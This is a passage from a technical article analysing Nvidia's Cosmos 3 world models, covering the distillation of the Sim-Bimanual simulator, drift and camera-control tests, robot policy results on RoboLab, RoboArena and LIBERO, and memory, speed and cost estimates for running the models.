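The fourth checkpoint, Transfer-Auto, still makes whole clips, in 35 steps. Nvidia converted it into Sim-Auto, with some loss of quality. When the models start without a camera image, the error in agreement between neighbouring cameras rises from 2.01 for Transfer-Auto to 2.60 for Sim-Auto, slightly worse than the 2.51 of the older Cosmos-Transfer2.5. Park also mentions two related models for surgical robots, one of which, Cosmos3-H-Dreams, has gone through the same kind of conversion.

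Sim-Transfer and Sim-Auto take the layout of the scene as an input. Only Sim-Bimanual has to predict how actions affect the objects in view, using one image, a description and the actions.

Each Sim-Bimanual action has 59 numbers: the 57 for a person in the table above, plus an opening width for each of two grippers. A mask marks the fields that a recording lacks. Cosmos 3 measures each pose from the previous frame, while Sim-Bimanual measures it from an anchor that moves forward every 16 frames. If a gripper advances steadily by 2 centimetres over 16 frames, the Cosmos 3 format records sixteen shifts of 1.25 millimetres, small enough for measurement noise to matter. The anchored format records 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and so on up to 20 millimetres. Measuring every pose from the first frame would also avoid the tiny steps, but the numbers would keep growing in a long recording.

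### Why small errors grow

Sim-Bimanual needs about 112 chunks for 30 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If each chunk shifted a cup by 1 millimetre in a random direction along a line, the cup would typically end up about 1 centimetre from where it should be. If every shift were in the same direction, the error would be 11 centimetres.

In practice it can get worse than this, because the errors also change the network's input. A generator trained only on recorded footage has never had to continue from a frame in which a cup is slightly smeared. It may smear the cup further in the next frame, and after a few seconds the input no longer resembles anything in its training data.

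### Four stages of conversion

Sim-Bimanual went through the same four stages as Sim-Transfer, with its own data and settings.

Nvidia first trained Nano for 35,000 steps on camera, robot and human recordings of up to 901 frames, or 30 seconds. Attention still worked in both directions, so a frame at second 5 could depend on an action at second 20. A caption written from the whole video might say that the gripper lifts a pair of slippers off the floor, and the generator could then predict the outcome from the text without using the actions. For the robot and human recordings that it captioned itself, Nvidia therefore used a language model to reduce each caption to the starting situation, for example that the slippers are on the floor beside the cabinet.

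For the next 8,000 training steps, the network no longer had access to later actions or frames. It learned to predict each chunk from the actions so far and earlier frames, with those frames always taken from the real recording. This method, called *teacher forcing*, is efficient because the network can train on every chunk of a recording at once, but it doesn't train the network to handle errors in its own predictions.

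A further 4,000 steps reduced the denoising to four steps through *consistency distillation*. An ordinary generator can estimate the finished frames $f$ from any noisy version $x_\sigma$ by following its predicted velocity $v$ all the way to the end:

$$f(x_\sigma,\sigma) = x_\sigma - \sigma\,v(x_\sigma,\sigma)$$

At high noise levels this gives a blurred average of many possible videos. To avoid this, Nvidia kept a frozen copy of the previous stage's model as a teacher. The teacher takes one short step along its path, for example from a noise level of 0.8 to 0.7. The new model, the student, estimates the finished frames from both points, and training moves the estimate from 0.8 towards the one from 0.7. Each estimate is matched in this way to one at a lower noise level, down to zero noise, where the formula returns its input, the finished frames at the end of the teacher's path. The student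 therefore learns to jump to the end of one path instead of averaging over all of them.

When generating a chunk, the student estimates the finished chunk, adds back a smaller amount of noise and estimates again, making four estimates in total. Each step needs only one prediction because the student learned the effect of classifier-free guidance from the teacher's path, which already included it.

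In the last stage, the student generates whole rollouts, continuing from its own output. No recording shows the right continuation of a flawed frame, so Nvidia uses *distribution matching distillation*, which judges the result with two other models. The software adds noise to the student's video, and both models remove it. One is the frozen model from the first stage, which was trained on real footage. The other trains continuously on the student's videos, so it learns their typical faults. If the frozen model restores a table top to a brightness of 0.6 and the other restores it to 0.7, the student's tables are probably too bright, and the update makes them darker.

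The stage is short, and the chosen checkpoint was taken after 230 updates to the student and 1,150 to the model that tracks it. With Sim-Auto, too few updates left objects floating and too many made the video flicker.

To save memory during this training, Nvidia computes the correction only for the last denoising step of each chunk and treats all earlier frames as fixed. The student learns to continue sensibly from a frame with a smeared cup, but it gets no direct signal that a flawed frame at second 3 caused the smear at second 10.

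Nvidia compared the four stages on 30 robot recordings from AgiBot-GEAR, part of a public collection of two-armed robot data.

| After the stage | Denoising steps | Video quality | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 35 | 73.4 | 13.5 |
| No access to the future | 35 | 72.4 | 12.5 |
| Four-step distillation | 4 | 72.4 | 11.8 |
| Training on its own output | 4 | 74.3 | 13.5 |

The two middle stages together raised the squared error by about 45 per cent, while the quality score fell by only one point. This is another sign that the quality score barely measures whether the predicted outcome is correct. The last stage reversed the whole decline, but Nvidia cautions that it also switched to higher-resolution clips in that stage, so training on the model's own output may not account for all of the improvement.

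### Speed and memory

Sim-Bimanual generates an 8-frame chunk at 640 by 352 pixels in 166 milliseconds. The chunk takes 267 milliseconds to play, so the model runs faster than real time. This speed depends on a lightweight decoder. With the usual Wan 2.2 decoder, the model generates 35.0 frames per second. In a separate test of 80 camera movements, the quality score was 71.8 with the Wan 2.2 decoder and 70.9 with the lightweight one.

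Denoising takes about 89 milliseconds per chunk, and updating the stored history takes another 69. Cutting denoising from four steps to one would therefore reduce the total time by only about 40 per cent.

The model can produce output quickly and still respond late, because it needs all eight actions before it can start a chunk. If a person steers live at 30 actions per second, the first action of a chunk waits 233 milliseconds for the eighth, and its effect appears about 0.4 seconds after the person moved the control. A policy that plans several movements at once can send all eight together and avoid most of that delay.

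To keep this pace, the model stores only the first 8 compressed frames and the most recent 56, which cover about seven and a half seconds of robot video. As with Sim-Transfer, an object that stays hidden for longer may look different when it reappears. During training the model could use the full 30 seconds, so the tests also measure how well it performs with a shorter history.

### Measured drift

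Nvidia measured drift as the difference in quality scores between the first and last parts of a video. For robots, it replayed the recorded actions of 232 half-minute segments from AgiBot-World and 100 from AgiBot-GEAR. It compared Sim-Bimanual with DreamDojo, another robot world model from 2026.

| Test | Model | Quality | Drift | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot-World | Sim-Bimanual | 76.1 | 0.012 | 14.4 |
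| AgiBot-World | DreamDojo 14B | 74.9 | 0.013 | 12.4 |
| AgiBot-GEAR | Sim-Bimanual | 74.5 | 0.019 | 14.0 |
| AgiBot-GEAR | DreamDojo 14B | 73.0 | 0.022 | 12.1 |

The drift figures appear to use a scale from 0 to 1, so Sim-Bimanual's score changes by one to two points out of 100 over 30 seconds. Its pictures hold up well by this measure, but they match the recording much less well. At 14.4 decibels, a typical pixel is off by 19 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 5 per cent for Super in the earlier test. The two tests use different data and settings, so these errors aren't directly comparable, but the Sim-Bimanual results show that a video can stay sharp for 30 seconds without accurately showing what happened.

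These robots also drive around, and a slight error in the camera's direction puts every edge in the wrong place, so part of the error is harmless. In one example, the robot crosses a room, takes a tissue and carries it to a bin. In DreamDojo's prediction, the floor and furniture change after the robot has moved, while Sim-Bimanual's prediction keeps more of the original room. Sim-Bimanual's lead may come partly from its training, which included other AgiBot recordings. Nvidia notes that the two models' training data differ.

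To test camera control, Nvidia specified a camera path, had each model generate a minute of video, and used a program called ViPE to estimate the camera's path in that video. "Path error" is the distance between the estimated and requested paths after the software has aligned them. Sana-WM and LingBot-World 2.0 are interactive world models from 2026 with dedicated camera controls.

| Test | Measure | Sim-Bimanual | LingBot-World 2.0 | Sana-WM |
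|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIBench-G, 300 scenes | Quality | 73.9 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| | Drift | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| | Path error | 4.71 | 4.17 | 6.48 |
| Sana-WM-Bench, 80 simple paths | Quality | 77.3 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| | Drift | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| | Path error | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| Sana-WM-Bench, 80 hard paths | Quality | 76.4 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| | Drift | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| | Path error | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

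Sim-Bimanual scores much higher than the others on quality, including on the Sana-WM team's benchmark. It doesn't follow the camera path much better than the others on the hard set, and LingBot-World 2.0 follows it more closely on PAIBench-G. If the alignment also rescales the path, as this method usually does, a camera that traces the right curve but covers only half the distance isn't penalized.

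The one-minute Sana-WM-Bench videos last about twice as long as the longest training clips, but at 16 frames per second they have only 961 frames, compared with 901 in those clips. Nvidia has therefore shown that the model is stable for about as many frames as it trained on. These videos don't establish how it behaves after five minutes, which matters for a robot that has to clear a whole kitchen.

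### Testing a policy inside the model

Robot developers could use Sim-Bimanual to train or test a policy without anyone having to put the cup back after each attempt. At 48.1 frames per second, it simulates a 30-second attempt in about 19 seconds on one processor, so 1,000 attempts take a little over five hours.

All the tests above replayed predetermined actions. When a policy chooses the actions, each one depends on the generated picture, and an error in the picture can go undetected. If the generated cup drifts 2 centimetres to the left, the policy reaches for it there, the generator shows a clean grasp, and the attempt counts as a success. On a real table, the same movement would have missed the cup. The simulator behind Sim-Transfer would detect the miss, but Sim-Bimanual has no record of the cup apart from its generated pictures.

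For this reason, O'Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, argues that computing the geometry first with a physics engine is far more reliable for validating robot policies than "hoping a network memorized inertia". He gives no measurements, but the design of the two systems supports his claim for contact and position. His argument is weaker for objects that simulators model badly, such as a wet cloth or a torn bag, where a network trained on thousands of hours of video of hands at work might predict better.

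Nvidia's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* states that contact mechanics, task success and closed-loop policy behaviour "require dedicated evaluation". The paper's only closed-loop robot test used Sim-Transfer and compared two simulated views, so it didn't involve a real robot.

A convincing test would take several policies whose success rates on a physical robot are known, run each of them inside the model, and check whether the scores come out in the same order and at about the same level. The level matters because a world model may overestimate success. Robot training videos are mostly demonstrations, and people tend to keep the successful ones, so the training data probably shows far more cups being lifted than dropped. If the model turns half of all near misses into grasps, a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and misses narrowly in the rest would score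 80 per cent. Running more attempts inside the model would reduce the random error in that score but would not correct the bias.

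## Controlling robots

Cosmos 3 can also act as a policy, choosing a robot's movements and predicting their visible result at the same time. Many competing policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers build them by adding a part that outputs movements to a vision-language model and training the network on recordings of robots at work. The strongest VLA in Nvidia's June tests was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. A VLA usually learns from a recording only how the arm moved. If a gripper lifts a full glass by the rim and the water tilts, the training penalty depends only on the gripper's movements, so the VLA isn't trained to predict what happens to the water.

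Nvidia calls its alternative a *world action model*. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* argues that the vision-language part of a VLA has learned to describe the world but not to predict how it will change after the robot acts. A video model has already been trained to make that kind of prediction on hundreds of millions of clips, most of them without action data. It then trains on robot recordings to predict the frames as well as the actions, so it also learns where the glass and the water go.

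This is a plausible reason to expect better control, but predicting well doesn't guarantee choosing good actions. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions and video, and this training doesn't reward it for keeping the glass upright. The network also has to compute the video, even when only the actions are needed.

### From three pictures to 32 movements

Nvidia tested the idea with Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID, which it made by training Nano further on DROID, a collection of 76,000 recordings (about 350 hours) covering 86 tasks in 564 scenes. Every recording shows the same type of robot, a Franka Panda arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. Nvidia left out idle stretches and failed attempts, which keeps the policy from imitating mistakes but also removes examples of how to recover from them.

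One of the tasks Nvidia ran on a physical robot was "put the screwdriver and the glove in the purple container". Three cameras film the scene, one on the wrist and two beside the robot. The software combines their pictures into a single image, with the wrist view at 640 by 360 pixels above the other two at 320 by 180 each. The wrist view gets four times as many pixels as either of the others, which helps because it shows the fingers meeting the screwdriver. The policy receives this image and the current state of the arm's joints.

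The generator uses these inputs and the instruction to produce 32 actions and the matching video frames. It removes the noise in four steps instead of the usual 50. Guidance requires two predictions per step, so Nvidia runs them in parallel on two processors. Each action has eight numbers: a target position for each of the seven joints and one value for the gripper. A controller then moves the arm through the 32 targets at 15 per second.

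In mid-training, Cosmos 3 learned actions as changes in the gripper's pose. The policy outputs joint positions instead, so Nvidia gave it new action layers and trained them from scratch. Any benefit from mid-training must therefore come from the weights that all bodies share. Joint positions also tie the output to this type of arm, because the same seven angles would put another robot's gripper somewhere else.

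To save time, the software doesn't decode the predicted frames into a visible video, but it still has to remove their noise. Nvidia's *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), the page for the smaller version of the policy, gives a processing size of 544 by 736 pixels, or 391 tokens per compressed frame. The 32 future frames make eight compressed frames, or 3,128 tokens, compared with 32 action tokens. If Nano uses the same size, about 99 per cent of the tokens it denoises belong to the undecoded video.

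At 15 actions per second, a plan of 32 actions lasts 2.13 seconds. If someone moves the glove just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the arm keeps reaching for the old position until the next plan takes effect. Computing that plan adds to the delay, by about 1.5 seconds when Nvidia measured the Edge version on its fastest on-board computer. Even if the robot prepares each plan while carrying out the previous one, it could take up to 3.7 seconds to respond. In that time, a ball rolling at 20 centimetres per second would travel about 73 centimetres.

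A developer could have the arm carry out only the first eight actions before looking again. This would shorten the wait to about half a second, but each new plan would have to be ready in that time. In both cases, a separate system needs to stop the arm if a person's hand gets in the way.

The policy also receives only current images, so if the instruction is to shake a bottle three times, it has no record of how many shakes it has done. Docca describes a separate Nvidia project, RoboTTT, which lets a policy use a visual history about a thousand times longer than the leading policies can.

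### RoboLab, then and now

RoboLab is a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks. In Nvidia's June test, each policy attempted every task ten times at each of three levels of instruction specificity. A vague instruction might be "put the fruit away", and a specific one "pick up the banana and put it in the bowl". All the policies had trained on DROID. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | All tasks, vague | All tasks, default | All tasks, specific | Complex tasks, vague | Complex tasks, specific |
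|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID | 20.6 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 4.1 | 29.4 |
| The same without mid-training | 16.7 | 28.1 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 21.8 |
| π0.5 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| DreamZero | 14.9 | 25.7 | 23.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With specific instructions, the Cosmos policy beats π0.5 by 11.6 points overall and succeeds twice as often on complex tasks. With vague instructions, both policies' success rates fall by almost half. Both almost always fail when they have to work out several steps from such instructions. Of 170 attempts at complex tasks with vague instructions, the Cosmos policy completed seven and π0.5 nine. The difference means little, but it contradicts the statement in *Cosmos 3* that the policy surpasses all earlier models at every level of instruction and difficulty.

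For the row without mid-training, Nvidia trained the policy on DROID directly after pre-training. This version ties with π0.5 on default instructions and leads by 2.1 points on specific ones, so most of the finished policy's lead comes from mid-training. Nvidia credits the action data in that stage, although the stage also included other new material.

A tie with π0.5 is a good result for a video model, because this version had trained on no robot actions before DROID's 350 hours. π0.5 had trained on tens of thousands of hours of real robot data, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay on robot benchmarks. Training on video appears to have replaced a large amount of robot data, although Nano also has about five times as many parameters as π0.5. DreamZero, an earlier Nvidia world action model, has 14 billion parameters and does worse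 than π0.5, so neither size nor video prediction guarantees a better policy.

With default instructions, the Cosmos policy's largest lead over π0.5 is in what RoboLab calls relational tasks, which involve counting, spatial relations or several objects. It succeeds in 49.3 per cent of these, against 33.8 per cent for π0.5. This lead isn't obviously a benefit of predicting physics, which should help most with procedural tasks such as stacking objects or turning them over. In those, the Cosmos policy succeeds in 27.3 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 21.8 per cent, a difference of 12 attempts out of 220. In tasks that depend on recognising colours, sizes or types of object, the rates are 26.1 and 23.8 per cent. The Cosmos policy's movements are also smoother and faster, with the gripper averaging 7.1 centimetres per second against 5.4 for π0.5.

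Nvidia's staff run the RoboLab tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to submit inflated scores but also means that Nvidia was judging its own model. Nvidia's policy has since dropped from first to eighth place. The next table shows selected entries, as of 5 December 2026, from Nvidia's leaderboard, which ranks policies by their success with default instructions.

| Rank | Policy | Approach | Parameters | Success rate |
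|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Language-model agent | Not given | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | Not given | 57.1% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | World action model | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| 6 (tie) | Cosmic | Motion planner with neural networks | About 350 million | 42.3% |
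| 8 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| 11 (tie) | π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| 12 | DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| 13 | Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | World action model | 4 billion | 22.9% |

Because of ties, ten policies are ahead of Nvidia's. BiMind, a VLA half the size of Nano, beats every entry labelled as a world action model. Lakeside, in third place with 51.0 per cent, is labelled "LWM", which may stand for another kind of world model. The ranking therefore doesn't show which approach is better. Some entries also have more information. AMP1 and Cosmic, for example, use depth measurements, while the Cosmos policy has to estimate distance from ordinary pictures.

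### Tests on real robots

*RoboArena* describes a system for comparing policies on physical robots. It uses a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions, who choose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, then records a preference. A statistical model turns these preferences into ratings.

On 30 May 2026, the day before Cosmos 3's release, Nvidia's policy was first.

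| Policy | Rating | Standard deviation | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 1,870 | 122.1 | 20 |
| Spirit v1.6 | 1,785 | 43.0 | 157 |
| DreamZero | 1,732 | 37.5 | 211 |
| WALL-OSS | 1,657 | 66.4 | 48 |
| π0.5 | 1,555 | 24.3 | 799 |

Nvidia's policy led Spirit v1.6, a VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, by 85 points. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is √(122.1² + 43²), or about 129 points. If they are also normally distributed, the chance that Nvidia's policy was really better is about three in four. Its 315-point lead over π0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 comparisons.

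By 3 June, Spirit v1.6 had overtaken it with 1,924 points to 1,881, according to *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026). DreamZero was third with 1,763. Both leaders' ratings had risen within four days, so the order at the top was still unsettled when Nvidia published its claim to first place.

The ratings also depend on evaluators completing their work. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to compare policies but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. This could let a team drop comparisons that were going badly. RoboArena now marks policies with few comparisons.

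Even so, RoboArena provides the best evidence that the Cosmos policy works outside a simulator. Evaluators choose their own tasks, so a developer can't prepare for a fixed list. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a paper on a newer robot test, notes that rankings from this method matched an exhaustive comparison better than tests at a single site did. It also points out that RoboArena uses only the DROID robot, and that letting evaluators choose tasks makes it hard to change one factor at a time. A developer can learn that evaluators preferred one policy, but not whether it works better in dim light or with unfamiliar cups.

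Nvidia also reports that its policy often tries again after a failure and keeps going when a person interferes. That is encouraging for a policy trained without failed demonstrations, but Nvidia doesn't give a recovery rate. Because the policy plans 2.1 seconds at a time, a second attempt may come too late, for example if a cup has already rolled off the table.

### Other simulators and other robots

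MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark from the research institute AI2, varies conditions systematically. Its 11 manipulation tests include picking up, placing, opening and closing objects, and one version changes the camera position at random. On 20 June 2026, the Cosmos policy ranked first with an "oracle" success rate of 39.0 per cent. An oracle rate usually counts an attempt as a success if the robot reaches the goal at any point, even if it then drops the object. Nvidia used the same weights and settings as for RoboLab and RoboArena, so it didn't tune the policy for this test. The policy beat WALL-OSS-0.5 and TiPToP, a system that plans movements explicitly.

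To measure how much new training Cosmos 3 needs to control another robot, Nvidia used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks with two cameras. It trained two copies of Nano, one from before mid-training and one from after, then ran each task 50 times at every checkpoint.

| Training steps | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| 1,000 | 73.8% | 91.4% |
| 1,500 | 93.4% | 95.8% |
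| 2,000 | 95.2% | 97.4% |

On LIBERO, mid-training saves roughly a third of the steps needed to pass 90 per cent, but by the end of training the gap is only 11 attempts out of 500, which could be chance. On RoboLab, the gap was still almost ten points after full training. One likely reason is that LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks and in the same simulator it trained on, while RoboLab takes a policy trained on real recordings and tests it in simulated scenes it has never seen. If so, mid-training helps more with unfamiliar scenes than with learning a fixed set of tasks. Nvidia criticises robot benchmarks whose training and test pictures come from the same source.

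*Cosmos 3* presents LIBERO-10 as a new body for the model, but LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda, an arm that also appears in Nvidia's action data. The test therefore measures how well the model adapts to new cameras, scenes and controls more than how well it adapts to an unfamiliar robot.

Nvidia also tested whether data from one robot helps with another. It trained some copies of the model on one robot's recordings alone and others on an equal mixture of two robots' recordings, keeping the amount of training on the first robot the same. For a small arm called WidowX-250, adding data from Google's robot improved the policy's predicted video by 2.29 decibels, equivalent to 41 per cent less squared error, and made its actions more accurate. The gains were smaller or mixed for the Franka arms, which had only 23 and 4 hours of recordings in this study. A copy trained first on first-person video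 of people was also better at predicting video for the two-armed AgiBot robot, by 1.3 to 1.6 decibels late in training, but it had more training overall. None of these experiments measured whether the robots completed tasks.

### Later policies

The smaller Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID, released on 20 July, is small enough to fit on a robot's own computer, but this makes it much less capable. It succeeds in 22.9 per cent of RoboLab attempts, against 36.8 per cent for Nano's policy. It also does worse than π0.5, which has fewer parameters, so predicting video evidently doesn't make up for a weaker base model.

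Nvidia has also moved its GR00T line towards world action models. GR00T N1.6, which scored 7.2 per cent on RoboLab with default instructions, was a VLA. In June, Nvidia said its GEAR research team was using Cosmos 3 to develop video action models for games, simulations and real robots. GR00T 2, which followed in November, predicts the results of its actions. It was not on the RoboLab leaderboard on 5 December.

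Outside developers have adapted Cosmos 3 to other robots. *Cosmos3-Nano G1 BrainCo Policy SFT* adapts it to the Unitree G1 humanoid with BrainCo hands. It outputs 26 numbers per action and plans 16 actions, or 1.07 seconds, at a time, half as far ahead as Nvidia's DROID policy. For *cosmos3-dk1-cartesian*, the developer andreaskoepf trained Nano on recordings from the two-armed DK-1 robot and kept Cosmos 3's original action format, which represents actions as changes in pose. These projects show that people outside Nvidia can change the robot and the action format, but they can't confirm Nvidia's benchmark results because neither robot matches the DROID arm.

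OpenTau, a robot-learning library, keeps Cosmos 3's reasoner frozen and attaches a separate action network, which makes the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its success or failure therefore wouldn't be evidence about the value of predicting video. Atomic-WAM and OASIS WAM, two policies slightly ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos policy on RoboLab, also have about 16 billion parameters and need 40 gigabytes of memory. Each adds a vision-language model. They may be built on Nano, but the leaderboard doesn't list their base model.

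The strongest competition now comes from general language models that control robots by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. On 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robot control. Nine of the top ten policies were less than three months old, so at most one could date from June.

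These agents are still slow and expensive. Playground found that the best agent finished about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Each completed task took roughly 30 minutes and cost roughly $115 in model use. The delay matters on real robots because a tipping cup, unlike a simulation, can't be paused while the agent thinks. The Cosmos policy's two-second plans are slow for catching the cup but fast enough to keep an arm moving continuously.

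## Running and adapting the models

A processor needs enough memory for the model's weights and the clip it is generating. The memory for the weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes each one uses. Nvidia publishes Cosmos 3 in BF16, a two-byte number format, so Nano's 16 billion parameters need 32 GB. The eight-bit format FP8 halves that, and four-bit formats halve it again. The table shows the hardware that Nvidia's *Model Matrix* recommends.

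| Model | BF16 | FP8 | Four bits | Recommended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | Jetson AGX Orin or Thor (computers for robots), RTX PRO 6000 |
| Nano | 32 GB | 16 GB | 8 GB | RTX PRO 6000, H100, B200 |
| Super | 128 GB | 64 GB | 32 GB | H200, B200, GB200 |

Generating video takes more memory than the weights alone. *Cosmos3-Nano*, a community recipe for the open-source serving program vLLM-Omni, lists a peak of about 49 GB for one 720p clip. If all the weights were loaded, the clip accounted for roughly 17 GB of that. Super's weights would just fit on one H200, which has 141 GB, but the remaining 13 GB would be less than Nano needed for its clip. vLLM's *Cosmos3-Super* therefore divides the weights among two or eight processors.

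### Time per clip

In November, Nvidia (2026) published a guide to running Nano on ordinary graphics cards, including the RTX 5070, which has only 12 GB of memory. The next table compares that card with data-centre processors. The recipe that lists the time for Super does not state a resolution, but its example request is for a 720p clip of 189 frames, or about eight seconds.

| Model | Hardware | Steps | Time per clip | Processor time per clip |
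|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 1 B300 | 35 | 93 s | 93 s |
| Nano | 1 RTX 5070 | 35 | 2,625 s | 2,625 s |
| Super | 2 H200 | 50 | About 180 s | About 360 s |
| Super | 8 H200 | 50 | About 55 s | About 440 s |

The RTX 5070 takes 44 minutes to generate eight seconds of video, which is fast enough for trying out a prompt but far too slow for producing a dataset.

Long clips take more time to generate per second of video than short ones, because attention compares every picture token with every other. On the B300, Nano takes 33 seconds to generate 93 frames (about four seconds of video) and 93 seconds to generate 189 (about eight), so doubling the length almost triples the time. A team that only needs the moment when a forklift hits a shelf can save a lot of time by generating the shorter clip.

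Nvidia's software also runs safety filters by default, which screen prompts and blur faces in the output. The filters barely increase the time it takes to generate a video. The blurring is a bigger concern for training data, because a camera system trained on the clips would learn from footage of workers with blurred faces. Developers can turn the filters off.

### Ways to save time and memory

Because the reasoner's tokens never depend on the generator's, the software can process the text once per clip and store the result without changing the output. The stored result for the longest permitted prompt, 4,096 tokens, takes up about 0.6 GB, calculated from the dimensions of Nano's layers. For a 720p clip with 43,000 picture tokens, this removes at most about a tenth of the tokens from each step. The saving is much larger for a single picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has only 1,024 tokens,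 because a 2,000-token description would otherwise triple the work.

*Cosmos 3* reports that making the two predictions for guidance at the same time, on two processors, nearly halves the time per step. Software can also divide a clip's tokens among several processors. The eight-processor set-up for Super does both, with four processors on each prediction. It finishes a clip about three times as fast as two processors do, but uses roughly a fifth more total processor time because the processors have to exchange data. Using all eight together is therefore better for a developer waiting for one clip, while four pairs working on separate clips would produce a large dataset sooner.

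Neighbouring denoising steps often repeat almost the same calculation. For example, the outline of a forklift in a generated video hardly changes between steps 20 and 21. Cache-DiT saves computation by reusing some of one step's results in the next. *Cosmos 3* describes the effect on quality as negligible but gives no measurements, so a team that needs brief contacts between objects to look right should compare clips made with and without Cache-DiT.

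Lower precision saves memory and usually time, but it rounds numbers more coarsely. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent 128 different values, while the most common FP8 format can represent eight. The FP8 version of Nano in Nvidia's November guide keeps the attention calculation in BF16, which limits the rounding error. Nvidia calls the quality of FP8 output "acceptable" but hasn't published scores, and Nano's model page still lists BF16 as the only tested format. Jetson AI Lab, Nvidia's site for users of its robot computers, gives instructions for running a four-bit version of Nano's reasoner on a Jetson Thor.

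The November guide's method for running Nano on a 12 GB card keeps most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copies them to the card as needed. This lowers peak use on the card to 10.7 GB, but the test computers had about 128 GB of ordinary memory. The copying probably causes little of the 44-minute wait. Each prediction requires copying the generator's 16 GB of weights. With two predictions in each of 35 steps, that comes to 1,120 GB, which takes 45 seconds at an assumed 25 GB per second. The rest of the wait is mostly due to the card's slower arithmetic, which more memory wouldn't speed up.

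The same method would be too slow for a robot policy. Copying 16 GB for each of four steps would take at least 2.6 seconds, longer than the 2.1 seconds of movement in one of the DROID policy's plans.

The largest speedup comes from the four-step versions of Super's image and video specialists, which Nvidia's code repository lists as 17 to 25 times faster than the originals. This matches the drop in passes through the generator, from 70 or 100 (35 or 50 steps with guidance) to four (four steps without guidance). The faster video model also did at least as well in the public votes, so there is little reason to use the original for video from a starting image. The repository includes scripts for training such versions, but describes the scripts as demonstrations.

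### Why batching doesn't help a robot

A processor can generate several clips in one batch. It then reads each weight from memory once for all of them and spends less time starting new calculations. Nvidia measured the gain in clips per hour for 189-frame videos:

| Processor | Nano, 256p | Nano, 480p | Super, 256p | Super, 480p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| GB200 | 40% | 2% | 9% | 1% |

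At 480p, one clip keeps the processor busy, so batching helps little. At 720p, a second clip exceeds the token limit. The 256p batches contained six clips, Nvidia's stated maximum, although about 25 clips of 320 by 192 pixels would fit within the token limit.

Nvidia processes robot requests one at a time and uses extra processors to make each one faster. A request is only a few thousand tokens, so in principle it could benefit from batching. But each robot has only one current view to plan for, so a batch would have to combine requests from several robots. With six robots, the first request would have to wait for the sixth, and a cup on the table might have moved by then.

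### What 10,000 clips cost

At 93 seconds per clip, generating 10,000 clips of forklifts and workers with Nano would take 258 hours on one B300, or about 32 hours on eight. The clips would total just under 22 hours of video.

This estimate assumes 189-frame 720p clips generated from text in BF16, one at a time, with 35 steps and no safety filters. It also assumes that the team keeps every clip, and it leaves out loading the model, expanding the prompts and checking the results. The next table changes some of these assumptions.

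| Set-up | Processor-hours for 10,000 clips |
|---|---|
| Nano on B300, 35 steps | 258 |
| Nano on B300, 50 steps | 369 |
| Nano on B300, 35 steps, 60 per cent of clips usable | 431 |
| Super on pairs of H200s, 50 steps | 1,000 |
| Nano on an RTX 5070, 35 steps | 7,291 |

Video transfer needs more computation than any of the B300 figures indicate. It uses twice as many picture tokens and 150 passes instead of 70, so a clip of the same length takes at least four times as much computation.

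Prices from DeepInfra, a hosting company, provide a rough check. It lists *Cosmos3-Nano* at $0.0108 per second of 480p video and 2.25 times as much for 720p. The 10,000 clips would cost about $1,900, or $7.40 for each of the 258 hours. That is a plausible price for renting a processor of this class, though DeepInfra may use different hardware and settings. Generating the clips is therefore cheap compared with paying people to inspect them.

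### Cosmos 3 Edge

Edge has 4 billion parameters, about 2 billion each in its reasoner and generator. Nvidia trained Edge's language model from scratch instead of starting from Qwen3-VL. The design largely follows another Alibaba model, Qwen3-1.7B, with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token.

Nvidia built Edge for its Jetson on-board computers. Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Edge* gives the reasoner's speed as 57.6 tokens per second on AGX Thor and 38.9 on the older AGX Orin. At those speeds, a 128-token answer takes about 2.2 seconds on Thor and 3.3 on Orin. A forklift travelling at 3 metres per second covers almost 7 metres in 2.2 seconds, so a collision warning would have to be a word or two. The reasoner alone runs on the Orin Nano, which has 8 GB of memory, but the full model needs a 32 GB device.

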